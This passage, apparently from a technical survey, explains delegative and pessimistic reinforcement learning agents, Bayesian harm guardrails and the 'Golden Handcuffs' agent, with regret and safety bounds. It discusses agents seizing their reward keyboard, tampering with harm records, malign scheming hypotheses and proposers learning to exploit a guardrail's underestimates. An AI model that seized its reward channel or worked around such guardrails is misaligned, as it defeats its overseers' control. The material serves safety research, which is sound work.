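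In Kosoy's pair of worlds, each of the two actions is right in one world and fatal in the other. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the advisor would never take the recommended action if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates on its first step. The advisor then takes the good action, which it would have had zero probability of taking under the false hypothesis. The agent can therefore rule out that hypothesis after one delegation, and its regret is zero in both worlds.

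The choice between staying and leaving takes longer. A sane advisor always stays in the bad world. Suppose that in the good world she leaves with probability 0.2 on each step and otherwise wastes time by staying. When the agent draws the bad world, it stays without asking, because she might stay in either world. When it draws the good world, its plan is to leave, but she would never leave in the bad world, so the agent delegates.

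If the advisor leaves, the agent learns that the world is good. Each time she stays, the odds of the good world fall by a fifth. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent discards the good world after she has stayed 14 times, and then it stays for good. If the world is bad, staying is optimal and the regret is zero. If the world is good, there is a 0.8^14 chance, or about 4%, that she stays 14 times in a row and the agent wrongly gives up on leaving.

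That 4% chance means an average loss of about 0.02 per step, far below the 0.25 that no unaided agent can beat, but regret still grows linearly in T. To make the regret sublinear, the threshold has to fall as the horizon grows. A threshold of 0.005 allows 24 delegations and reduces the chance of this mistake to about 0.5%.

### The regret bound

Write H for the horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) if the agent multiplies the reward of each further step by γ. Kosoy measures regret as a share of the maximum possible reward. Averaged over the N hypotheses, it is at most

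C × [ ηN + τ/m + √(m ln N / (ηH)) + m ln N × (1/ε + |A|) / (η²H) ],

where C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and τ measures how costly a harmless mistake can be. The first term covers the danger of discarding the true hypothesis. The second covers intervals that end in a worse state than they should have, though not in a trap. The third is the reward lost while following wrong hypotheses, and the fourth is the loss from delegating.

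The terms pull in different directions. A lower threshold makes the first term smaller and the last two larger, and longer intervals reduce the second term at the expense of the last two. If η shrinks as H^(−1/4) and m grows as H^(1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. With the best settings, the regret in every one of the N worlds is less than

C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4) × H^(−1/4),

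provided that the horizon is long enough. Multiplied by H, this is the rate of H^(3/4) in ordinary units. It is slow, since lengthening the horizon from ten thousand steps to a hundred million reduces the average loss per step only tenfold.

The number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4), because each one is informative. When the agent delegates a recommended action, there are at least two hypotheses with weight η or more such that the advisor takes the action with probability above ε under one and never takes it under the other. Her choice therefore provides information on the order of ηε. The agent has only ln N to learn in total, so it delegates on the order of ln N/(ηε) times.

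An agent that always delegated would do worse than Kosoy's agent. In a bandit where every arm is safe, an advisor who picks arms at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/|A|, and always delegating to her would lead to linear regret. Kosoy's agent can start with an advisor this poor and end up close to optimal.

A worse advisor raises the bound on regret surprisingly little. With two actions, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples that bound, but multiplies the bound on delegations by about 28. The quantity τ depends on mixing time, which is how long the world takes to settle into its long-run pattern under the best policy. If the distance from that pattern halves at every step, τ is at most about 4. If it shrinks by only 1% per step, τ is at most about 200, and the bound on regret is about 2.5 times as large as in the halving case.

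The number of hypotheses matters far more. With C set to 1, two actions, an ε of 0.1 and the τ of the staying-or-leaving example, the bound falls below 1 and becomes informative at a horizon of about 700 steps for two hypotheses, and about 10^20 steps for a thousand. The true regret may be much lower, and Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of states and actions are possible. But the theorem as it stands gives no useful guarantee for an agent with a rich set of hypotheses.

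### Why some chance of a trap remains

The 2019 advisor never enters a trap, but the agent still can if it discards the true hypothesis. Suppose the agent, while it stays, watches a light that flashes somewhat more often in the good world than in the bad one. If the world is bad but the light happens to flash unusually often, the posterior of the bad world can fall below η, and the agent then discards that hypothesis. The advisor doesn't avoid the exit under any remaining hypothesis, so the agent leaves without asking.

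The agent rarely discards the true hypothesis. Averaged over the prior, a hypothesis with a posterior below η is true less than a fraction η of the time, and the agent can discard at most N − 1 of its N hypotheses. The chance of discarding the true one is therefore at most η(N − 1).

If η were constant, this chance would be constant and regret would be linear. The designer therefore has to set η and m for a particular horizon, which is why Kosoy says that the algorithm is "not anytime". Ignoring constants, the settings that minimise the bound use an η of about 0.1 for a horizon of ten thousand steps and 0.01 for a hundred million. Even a 1% chance of discarding the truth about a fatal mistake would be worrying in a surgical robot.

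The theorem holds for any η, so the designer can choose a lower threshold than the one that minimises the bound, which makes the agent delegate more. With two hypotheses, two actions and an ε of 0.1, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the bound on delegations from about 80 to about 8,000, again ignoring the constant. Regret treats a fatal accident like any other loss of reward, so a designer who minds accidents more than wasted time has good reason to accept the extra delegations.

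### Corrupt states

So far, the reward the 2019 agent sees has been accurate. Kosoy also allows for corrupt states, in which the written reward differs from the intended one and the advisor may become unreliable. For instance, someone may have sabotaged the channel between the advisor and the agent, or manipulated the advisor.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires that the agent can avoid corruption for much longer than its horizon while keeping nearly all the attainable value. It also requires an advisor who acts as if the agent would do the worst possible thing once corruption occurred. Kosoy admits that this second requirement is much too strong, since by then an agent may have learned enough to notice the corruption and continue without the advisor.

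*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, a November 2017 revision of that year's setting (DIRL), weakens the requirements. The advisor can behave arbitrarily in corrupt states, as long as every path to them includes an action she would never take. The revision also covers partial corruption, in which her judgement is off by a limited amount. In that case, her reluctance to take the actions that lead to those states only has to outweigh the later error.

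For an agent that observes its reward, Kosoy replaces all corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single inescapable state that gives zero reward. The algorithm then avoids corruption as it would any other trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* proves the same rate of H^(3/4) under several assumptions. The advisor must never cause corruption, and must be sane as long as none has occurred. There must also be a way to avoid corruption with practically no long-run loss. Finally, any two hypotheses must assign the same reward to situations that are uncorrupted under both.

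One example is the household robot that finds that a shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Under one hypothesis the shower is truly worth the maximum reward, and under another the reading is corrupt. The sensor reports the same number in both cases, so the robot couldn't tell them apart by trying the shower. When the robot samples the first hypothesis, it delegates to the advisor because the second might be true. She avoids the shower when acting for the robot, which supports the second hypothesis and provides the evidence that was missing in the twin worlds of Everitt and colleagues.

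The robot needs a hypothesis in which the shower is corrupt, and an advisor who would never cause corruption by accident. Kosoy calls the requirement for such an advisor unrealistic for humans. It also makes the method unsuitable for Kosoy's ultimate goal of using AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe by herself.

### Are the right hypotheses the hard part?

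In June 2019 Rohin Shah, who had summarised this work in his newsletter on AI alignment, debated it with Kosoy online. Shah wondered whether traps deserved so much attention. He thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried much more about a system causing one deliberately, by optimising against people.

Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes can also be attributed to ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward channel doesn't know which states are corrupt. An agent may also give weight to a malign hypothesis, one that describes a scheming agent. This hypothesis predicts correctly for a long time and then makes a false prediction designed to lead the agent into disaster. At that point, Kosoy argued, the agent's hypotheses disagree about a critical action, so it delegates to the advisor, whose choice refutes the malign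 hypothesis.

Shah accepted that an agent shouldn't explore a state in which someone has scrambled a human's brain to make them give high rewards. But he thought the algorithm needed the right set of hypotheses, and that finding that set seemed to be the main difficulty.

Under a universal prior, a malign hypothesis ten bits shorter than the true one outweighs it about a thousandfold while their predictions agree, so the posterior of the true hypothesis can't rise above about 0.001. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent discards the true hypothesis at once and has nothing left to contradict the malign one when it starts making false predictions. The 2019 theorem avoids this problem by weighting all hypotheses equally. The October 2017 post extends its result to countably many hypotheses, but only in the limit of long horizons and without a convergence rate.

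Shah also worried that an agent may find a harmful plan that the advisor doesn't recognise as harmful. Suppose the agent has learned to maximise paperclips and has built a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips on its own. Shah couldn't see how delegation would help.

Kosoy imagined that the advisor would never do anything complicated that she didn't understand, so the agent couldn't either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the advisor could write her reasoning in a diary before carrying out a complicated plan. The agent would then have to write an explanation that the advisor could have written herself and would find convincing. Kosoy thought this wasn't enough, because the agent could write down every argument for its plan and none against it. She hoped to strengthen the approach with ideas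 from debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Shah liked this direction.

In the formal setting, the difficulty is that a sane advisor must avoid traps in *every state*, including states that she would never have brought about and that exist only because the agent built something. For example, a person who would never build a nanorobot may still press the button on one. Cohen and colleagues had the same worry about mentors who block dangerous actions. A diary helps only if it makes the danger recognisable.

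Shah then asked whether delegation was any safer than having a human review all of the agent's actions, or just took less human effort. Kosoy answered that the current version was more or less a way to do that review with less effort, but that the review should be rather conservative. A later version would limit how far the agent's policy could depart from the advisor's, so that the agent would act as the advisor would on her "best day". Even the current version saves considerable effort, since a full review covers every step, while the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon.

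Kosoy and Shah continued to disagree about the prior. Kosoy held that a safe agent needs essentially the same prior as a capable one, something like the universal prior but computationally feasible. Kosoy argued that any system intelligent enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already model people in detail, so modelling the advisor adds little difficulty. Shah suspected that the actual prior would contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also didn't expect future systems to have an explicit prior, or an implicit one much like the universal prior.

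Kosoy didn't think the prior had to be explicit. Kosoy defines an algorithm's prior roughly as whichever set of weights gives the best bound on the algorithm's Bayesian regret. According to a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those based on deep neural networks, has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior, but nobody yet knows how to describe that prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

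This makes it plausible that capable systems have a prior in Kosoy's sense, but not that the prior is good enough for delegation to work. The agent can correct a poor prior through experience only where it can safely try things. For irreversible steps, the correction has to come from the advisor. But the agent delegates to her only if it still gives enough weight to the hypothesis that predicts the trap, and designers can't check this if they can't describe the prior.

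## Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

Kosoy's agent plans for a single randomly drawn hypothesis and relies on its advisor whenever another hypothesis makes the plan look dangerous. The robots in Lavaland had no advisor, so they planned for the worst of several guesses about the reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines the two ideas in an agent that has a mentor and, when it acts for itself, plans for the worst of its plausible hypotheses. These hypotheses cover how the world works as well as what brings reward. The world may have infinitely many states and may never return to an earlier one.

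### The pessimistic agent

At each step, the agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. Starting from the top, it collects them until they hold more than a share β of the total. Call this set M. The agent then follows the policy

π* = argmax over π of min over ν in M of V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π under hypothesis ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. It works out the worst that each policy could do under any hypothesis in M, and picks the policy whose worst result is best. The designer sets β between 0 and 1. When β is close to 0, M contains only the most probable hypothesis, and the agent plans as if that hypothesis were true.

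Suppose the agent that can stay or leave assigns a posterior of 0.95 to the good world and 0.05 to the bad world. With a β of 0.9, M contains only the good world, so the agent leaves. With a β of 0.97, M also includes the bad world. Leaving is then worth 0 in the worst case and staying is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same posterior would leave, because leaving has an expected value of 0.95.

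An agent this cautious rarely tries anything new, so it needs a mentor to do so. Like Mentee, it has a separate prior over the policies that the mentor might be following. Before each action, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, and calculates the value X that this mentor would attain in this world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own plan, and defers if

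X > Y + Z,

where Z is a fresh random number above zero, for instance between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever Y is 0, which means that every policy could turn out to be worthless.

Suppose β is 0.97 and the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to leave at once or to stay for good. The probability that it draws both the good world and a mentor who leaves is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. X is then 1 and Y is 0.5, so the agent defers if Z is below 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore defers on about 12% of steps until the mentor first acts. If the mentor leaves, they both find out which world they are in. If the mentor stays, the agent concludes that the mentor always stays, so it never defers again. It doesn't conclude that the world is bad, although Kosoy's agent would treat the mentor's choice to stay as evidence of that.

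### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same history, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. They assume the agent's priors give weight to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. They also assume every reward the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive number, which ensures Y is 0 only finitely often.

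The reasoning is similar to that for Mentee. As long as the agent keeps deferring, the hypotheses in M come to predict the results of the mentor's behaviour correctly. The worst-case value of acting like the mentor then approaches its true value, and the agent wouldn't choose a policy with a lower worst-case value. Once the mentor no longer seems likely to earn noticeably more than the agent, X hardly ever exceeds Y + Z.

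The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor tosses a fair coin, so the mentor earns 0.75 on average. Whatever β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Strictly alternating between heads and tails wouldn't be enough, because with discounting the agent's value would fall below 0.75 whenever tails came next.

These results include no rate of convergence and, like Mentee's guarantee, concern only regret from the current history. A second theorem, about safety, distinguishes this agent from Mentee.

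### Events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories, each ending in an action. The event happens when someone takes an action that completes one of these histories, and it is unprecedented if it has never happened before, as when someone presses a certain red button for the first time. They prove that for any event E in a suitable class and any δ above zero, a sufficiently high β ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is never the first to cause E, however long it runs, so if E ever happens, the mentor caused it first.

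The proof relies on a hypothesis much like the one behind the dogmatic prior. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. As long as μ_E is in M, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else, or lets the mentor choose if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

It remains to show that μ_E stays in M. The set leaves out less than 1 − β of the posterior, so it must contain any hypothesis with at least that much weight. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions and keep their relative weights. The evidence can mislead the agent about μ, but only to a limited extent, because the posterior of the truth ever falls to a fraction f of its prior with probability at most f. The agent's chance of ever being the first to cause E is therefore at most

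(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the copy.

This bound shows why the prior has to include worlds in which the event is disastrous. If w(μ_E) were zero, the theorem would not guarantee that the agent avoids causing E. Cohen and Hutter therefore use a prior that covers every world a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. If one program can simulate the true world within those limits, and another can check quickly enough whether E has happened, the two together can simulate μ_E. The designers need only a rough idea of how hard E is to compute. They don't have to define E or even be able to recognise it.

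The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose the agent weights programs by length, as a universal prior does, and describing E takes 20 bits. The copy, μ_E, then has about a millionth of the weight of the true world, μ. Even if the agent is already nearly certain of everything else, a δ of 1% requires β to be about 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true world gains weight before the agent takes over. But longer observation doesn't change the ratio between the weights of μ and μ_E, because they differ only about what follows E. A β high enough for one event may also be too low for a more complicated one.

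The theorem covers only actions that cause an event immediately. Michael Cohen (2020), in a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, points out that taking an action that will eventually cause E is itself an event, but it may be much harder to compute than E. So the guarantee might cover the household robot cutting through a beam, but not loading the attic floor until it gives way a week later. Cohen and Hutter show that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent, even indirectly, because under μ_E the agent earns nothing afterwards. But the event could still happen as a side effect of something else the agent does.

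It also follows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided this is easy enough to compute. Cohen and Hutter call this principle "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later proposed replacing it with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### What the caution rules out

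The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic robot won't clear the attic before its mentor has cleared one, even if all its evidence suggests that the owners would be delighted. A positive reward after the mentor clears an attic refutes the hypothesis that clearing attics is fatal, but not the hypothesis that clearing them on a Tuesday is fatal. Hypotheses like the second take more bits to describe, so whether they are in M depends on β.

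*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, acknowledges that the agent can't act at all if every action has a plausible way of ending badly. It suggests being pessimistic only about certain questions, such as whether the agent is telling a lie, and staying neutral about others, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would preserve a lot of useful behaviour, but the designers would have to know which questions matter, which the original theorem didn't require. The post adds that too much pessimism at least fails gracefully.

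Cohen and Hutter give an informal reason to expect the agent to outperform a human mentor. An agent with a β of 0.99 should exploit roughly any pattern that is 99% likely to be real given the evidence, and they suspect people miss such patterns very often. But a β of 0.99 is far too low for the 20-bit event above. In his post, Cohen says he is unsure how useful the agent would be with a β high enough to make people confident of its safety. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, took the worry to be that such an agent may always defer.

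Stopping an agent from seizing control of its own reward may take much less pessimism than guaranteeing that it won't kill everyone. Suppose an operator in Oxford types in the agent's rewards. One hypothesis is that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another is that it depends on which keys someone presses. Both fit the evidence, and a Bayes-optimal agent might take over the keyboard to find out which is right. If M contains both, a pessimistic agent values a takeover no more than it would under the first hypothesis, where the takeover presumably leaves the operators dissatisfied. Cohen expects a much lower β to be enough here because the first hypothesis should have considerable weight. This protection requires the agent to have a hypothesis that describes the intended reward. The paper presents the argument as motivation and doesn't claim to settle the matter.

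Running the agent with a rich set of hypotheses is intractable. *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes an approximation in which a learner called the adversary searches for a model of the world that fits the data nearly as well as the best one but gives the agent low rewards. The agent then trains inside that model. Cohen warns that the safety results might not hold for approximations like this.

### Which numbers the designer has to know

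Cohen and co-authors later introduced an imitation learner in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It receives no reward and tries only to act as a demonstrator would, asking for help when plausible models of the demonstrator make different predictions. A parameter α sets how much weight a model needs to count as plausible. In the discussion of the post, Cohen and Kosoy compared what their agents require designers to know.

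Cohen said that to choose α, the designer only has to guess the prior weight of the truth, not to know how likely the demonstrator is to fall into each of possibly infinitely many traps. The pessimistic agent's β similarly depends on the prior weight of μ_E. The best regret bounds for Kosoy's agents require facts about the advisor, such as how rational she is or how often she takes an optimal action. A designer who doesn't know these can vary the settings with the horizon so that the assumptions eventually hold. Regret still vanishes as the horizon grows, but the designer no longer has a numerical bound for any particular horizon.

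Kosoy attributed the difference to what the agents are for. An imitator only has to do as well as its demonstrator, while Kosoy wants near-optimal performance even from an agent with a mediocre advisor, which requires stronger assumptions. The pessimistic agent is closer to the imitator, since its theorem guarantees only that it matches the mentor's performance.

Cohen cared most about the ratio of the agent's chance of doing something unsafe to the advisor's. Kosoy had no bound on that ratio. In Kosoy's 2017 version, the advisor's chance of an unsafe action on any one step is at most about e^(−b), where b is her rationality, while the agent's chance over the whole horizon t is at most about t^(2/3)/b. With a horizon of 1,000 and a b of 10,000, the agent's bound is about 1%, although the advisor would practically never act unsafely.

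Having to know only a prior weight is a modest requirement, but a low weight can make the agent ask far too often. One commenter imagined N equally weighted models of a demonstrator, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. The wrong models can disagree in a pattern that forces the imitator to ask at every decision, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1 divided by the correct model's prior weight.

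Kosoy sketched a better method, which assumes the designers know that the true model has a prior weight of at least p and that all malign models together have at most m. An imitator choosing between two actions queries the demonstrator only when the total weights of the models favouring each action differ by m or less. For simple deterministic models, this takes roughly log(1/m) + m/p queries. If the malign models have a hundred times the weight of the true one, the second term is about 100. But the commenter thought it quite possible that the ratio is 2^100 or more, which would require more queries than any demonstrator could answer.

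### A bound on the probability of harm

A developer may want to keep an existing agent and only block its dangerous actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use cautious hypotheses to do this. The paper treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and looks for an upper bound on its true probability. The hypotheses can disagree about what counts as harmful, so the developer doesn't need to specify an exact safety rule. But the developer does need data that is informative about harm, and the paper leaves how to produce it to future work.

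Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For a proposed action, let h(τ) be the probability of harm under hypothesis τ, and w(τ) the posterior weight of τ. The cautious hypothesis is the one that maximises

w(τ) × h(τ).

After enough data, the probability of harm h that the cautious hypothesis assigns is at least as high as the true probability. If the data are independent, the hypotheses are distinct and countable, and the true hypothesis has some prior weight, then the true hypothesis eventually has the largest weight. The cautious hypothesis then has no more weight than the true one, but its product of weight and h is at least as large, so its h can't be smaller.

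The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and the bound can fail with less data than that. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.1 and puts the probability of harm at 0.9, while a false one has a weight of 0.9 and puts it at 0.2. The products of weight and probability are 0.09 and 0.18, so the method picks the false hypothesis and reports a risk of 0.2.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes later. The true hypothesis may therefore never become the most probable one, but with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ times its prior, as in the proof for the pessimistic agent. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of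 the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is always among those kept. As long as it is, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis they keep.

A guardrail can use either bound to reject every action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. Suppose an agent proposes leaving, which is harmful only in the bad world, and the bad world has a posterior of 0.05. The average risk over the posterior is 0.05, so a guardrail using this average would let the agent leave if C were 0.1. A guardrail using either bound would reject leaving (with α = 0.01, for example), because both bounds equal 1 here.

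### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features on that list, and each pull adds random noise. The agent is given each arm's features and starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the expected average reward of the best of the ten arms, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the limit causes an explosion half the time.

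The experiment compared the two cautious guardrails with one that averaged over the posterior and one that was given the true hypothesis. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when C was 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of exploding. When C was small enough, it allowed almost none. The guardrail based on α rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the other way round. The guardrail that wrongly assumed independent data was about as conservative as the α guardrail with a low α.

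These results don't show that the cautious guardrails are better than averaging. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with a δ of 5% requires an α below about 0.00005, and a very low α made the guardrail reject almost everything. At higher values of α, the estimate was still above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for actions that weren't very dangerous. For actions with a true risk of 0.5, a high α usually led to an underestimate. The test also favored averaging, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent used as its prior. A cautious guardrail should help most when the prior is misleading, and the experiment didn't test that.

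### Harm that nobody records

A guardrail that learns from records of harm has the same difficulty as the agent with the keyboard in Oxford. Under one hypothesis, the harm variable indicates whether harm has occurred, and under another, whether someone has recorded it. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the recording works. If it fails, the data favour the hypothesis about records, so the guardrail learns that unrecorded harm doesn't count. With a small enough α, both hypotheses very probably stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can reject the first attempt at it, but after a successful attempt the bound may no longer protect anyone.

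Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. One is how to limit overcaution, since some simple hypothesis may always fit the data and make a harmless action look harmful. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter do. Three problems concern computation. The system has to estimate the posterior efficiently and find a cautious hypothesis each time the agent wants to act, and it probably has to work with partial explanations, because a complete hypothesis about the world is too large. Another open problem is how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something that can be assigned a probability.

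The last open problem is that a learned estimate of the risk will contain errors. A neural network can be badly wrong on unusual inputs, and the agent that proposes actions may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The theorem bounds the risk for every possible action, including those an adversary would choose, but only if the system calculates the posterior and the worst case correctly.

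## The Golden Handcuffs agent: treating novelty as danger

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed the Golden Handcuffs agent, which has its own reason to avoid unfamiliar actions, unlike an agent that relies on a guardrail to block its dangerous actions. Like AIXI, it maximises expected reward under a universal prior, but its prior allows rewards from −L to 1, where L is a large number that the designer chooses, even though the real rewards lie between 0 and 1.

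In an earlier example, an agent refused to leave because the designer had chosen to give a weight of 0.01 to a world where it loses 100 per step after leaving. A universal prior already gives some weight to a disaster following any event that a program can recognise, so here the designer only has to make L large enough for such small weights to matter. Suppose L is 2^20, or about a million. A chance of one in two million that leaving brings −L forever then cancels out the gain from 0.5 to 1, and the agent stays. The agent also won't leave for a small chance of a huge reward, because no hypothesis includes a reward above 1 per step.

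Ebtekar and Cohen also describe an equivalent version, in which the prior's rewards run from 0 to 1 and the designer rescales the real rewards to fit at the top of that range. With an L of about a million, they would all lie in the top millionth. The agent could then gain almost no reward from a new scheme but could lose almost all of it, which is the reason for the name.

### When a mentor takes over

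At each step, the agent follows the same routine.

1. If a mentor is partway through a turn, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates V, the value it expects from acting optimally under its posterior. If V is −1 or less, a mentor chooses this one action.
3. Whatever V is, the agent starts a longer mentor turn with probability t^(−1/3), where t is the number of the step. It draws a mentor at random, using odds that the designer fixed beforehand. The turn lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.
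4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action.

V is on the same scale as the rewards, so a steady reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. Since no real reward is negative, V can fall to −1 only if the agent assigns some probability to negative rewards, which it has never received. If L is about a million, a probability of roughly two in a million that every future reward will be −L is enough. A mentor then chooses one action at a time until V rises above −1 again.

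The random turns make up for the agent's reluctance to explore. An agent that stays has a V of about 0.5, so the second rule never brings in a mentor, and without the third rule the agent would stay forever. During a random turn, a mentor may leave, and the agent then sees the result. The turns get longer because a mentor's policy may produce good results only after a while.

Mentors' turns also get rarer, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, a turn that begins at step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the agent chooses its own actions for only about 100 steps between turns. Mentors therefore make about 70% of the choices at that point. Their share falls to about a quarter at step one billion and about 4% at step one trillion.

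### Matching the best mentor

At any step, let D be the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's, or 0 if the agent does at least as well. Both values start from the history the agent has actually reached. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of D² over the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) × ln T. For any fixed margin, the share of steps on which the agent trails the best mentor by at least that much therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows. The proof assumes that the prior gives the true world positive weight and that real rewards are never negative. The comparison includes only mentors whom the agent has at least some fixed chance of drawing.

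As with Mentee, the proof relies on the agent learning to predict what its mentors would earn. The true world has weight w, which limits the agent's total prediction error. A mentor could start a turn at any moment, so this error includes any misjudgement of what that mentor would earn.

The pessimistic agent of 2020 has a similar result for one mentor, but without a rate. The new theorem gives a rate, but its constants are enormous. Values under the prior span a range of L + 1, so a tiny error in a predicted probability can change a predicted value a lot, and the bound grows with L². The sum of D² can never exceed T, but with one mentor, L = 2^20, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), the bound is higher than T until T reaches about 3 × 10^43. The agent may learn far faster than the theorem guarantees.

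Like any guarantee about regret from the current history, the theorem doesn't count what the agent loses by entering a trap, so safety requires a separate theorem. Once the agent is in a trap, regret compares it with mentors who would start from inside the same trap.

### Picking out a moment

That theorem uses stopping complexity, a measure of how novel a moment is, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains it with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" requires about log N bits, which is 20 bits for the millionth exit. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" requires the same few bits however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't a valid instruction, because she can't know which exit is the last until she has passed it.

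The stopping complexity of a moment in an agent's history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history in order and halts at exactly that moment, without looking ahead. The moment when the household robot first empties an attic has a low stopping complexity, because a short program can halt at the first empty attic. An ordinary Thursday of cleaning several years later usually has a higher one, because a program that halts there has to count the days or describe that Thursday in detail.

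Only a few moments can be very novel. Each program halts at most once in a given history, so Andreev and colleagues show that fewer than 2^n moments have a stopping complexity below n bits, give or take a constant. However long the agent lives, programs shorter than ten bits can halt at only about a thousand moments. Ebtekar and Cohen mostly use a related quantity, M, the probability that a program made of random bits halts at exactly this moment. If the stopping complexity is k bits, M is at least 2^(−k), and the values of M over a whole history add up to less than 1.

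### Why the agent is never the first

By the safety theorem, if M is high enough, V is at most −1 and a mentor acts. The proof combines any program for a world that fits the history so far with any program that halts at the present moment. The resulting world behaves like the first one until the second program halts, then gives a reward of −L forever. The combined program needs only a fixed number of extra bits, i, to join its parts, so its weight is the product of the two programs' weights times 2^(−i).

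Adding up all such pairs, the agent must give a probability of at least 2^(−i) × M to the prospect that every reward from now on will be −L. If that doesn't happen, it can earn at most 1 per step, so

V ≤ 1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−i) × M.

This is −1 or less whenever M is at least 2^(i+1)/(L + 1). The same calculation applies just after an action, so if the best available action led to such a novel moment, V would already be −1 or less and a mentor would be choosing instead.

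Now let E be an event that a program can recognise from the history, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that does so. The moment when E first happens has a stopping complexity of at most K(E) plus a constant. It follows that there is a number C, the same for every event, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent is never the first to cause E while it acts for itself.

A dogmatic prior contains the same kind of punishing world, but someone has to give that world a large weight. Here the ordinary universal prior is enough because L multiplies its small weights. A large L also magnifies hypotheses that punish the agent for carrying on as usual. The theorem still rules out the agent causing a real disaster to avoid an imagined one, if the real disaster is a new event that L covers. Causing it would also have a value of −1 or less, so the agent either finds something better or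 hands over.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their guarantee, unlike the one for the 2020 agent, doesn't weaken as the true world gets more complicated. The earlier agent had to keep one hypothesis, the true world with a disaster attached, in its plausible set. The universal prior attaches a disaster to every world the agent still considers, so the disasters keep their share of the weight whichever world is true. Their guarantee also holds with certainty rather than with high probability, and its proof doesn't need realizability.

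Like the 2020 guarantee, this one covers only the action that completes an event, so it may not stop the robot from overloading the attic floor. But if L is large enough to cover the first cracked beam, a mentor takes over as soon as the crack appears in the robot's observations, and can shut the robot down. Ebtekar and Cohen rely on the same response to stop an agent that has begun to manipulate its reward with catastrophic results.

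### What the caution costs

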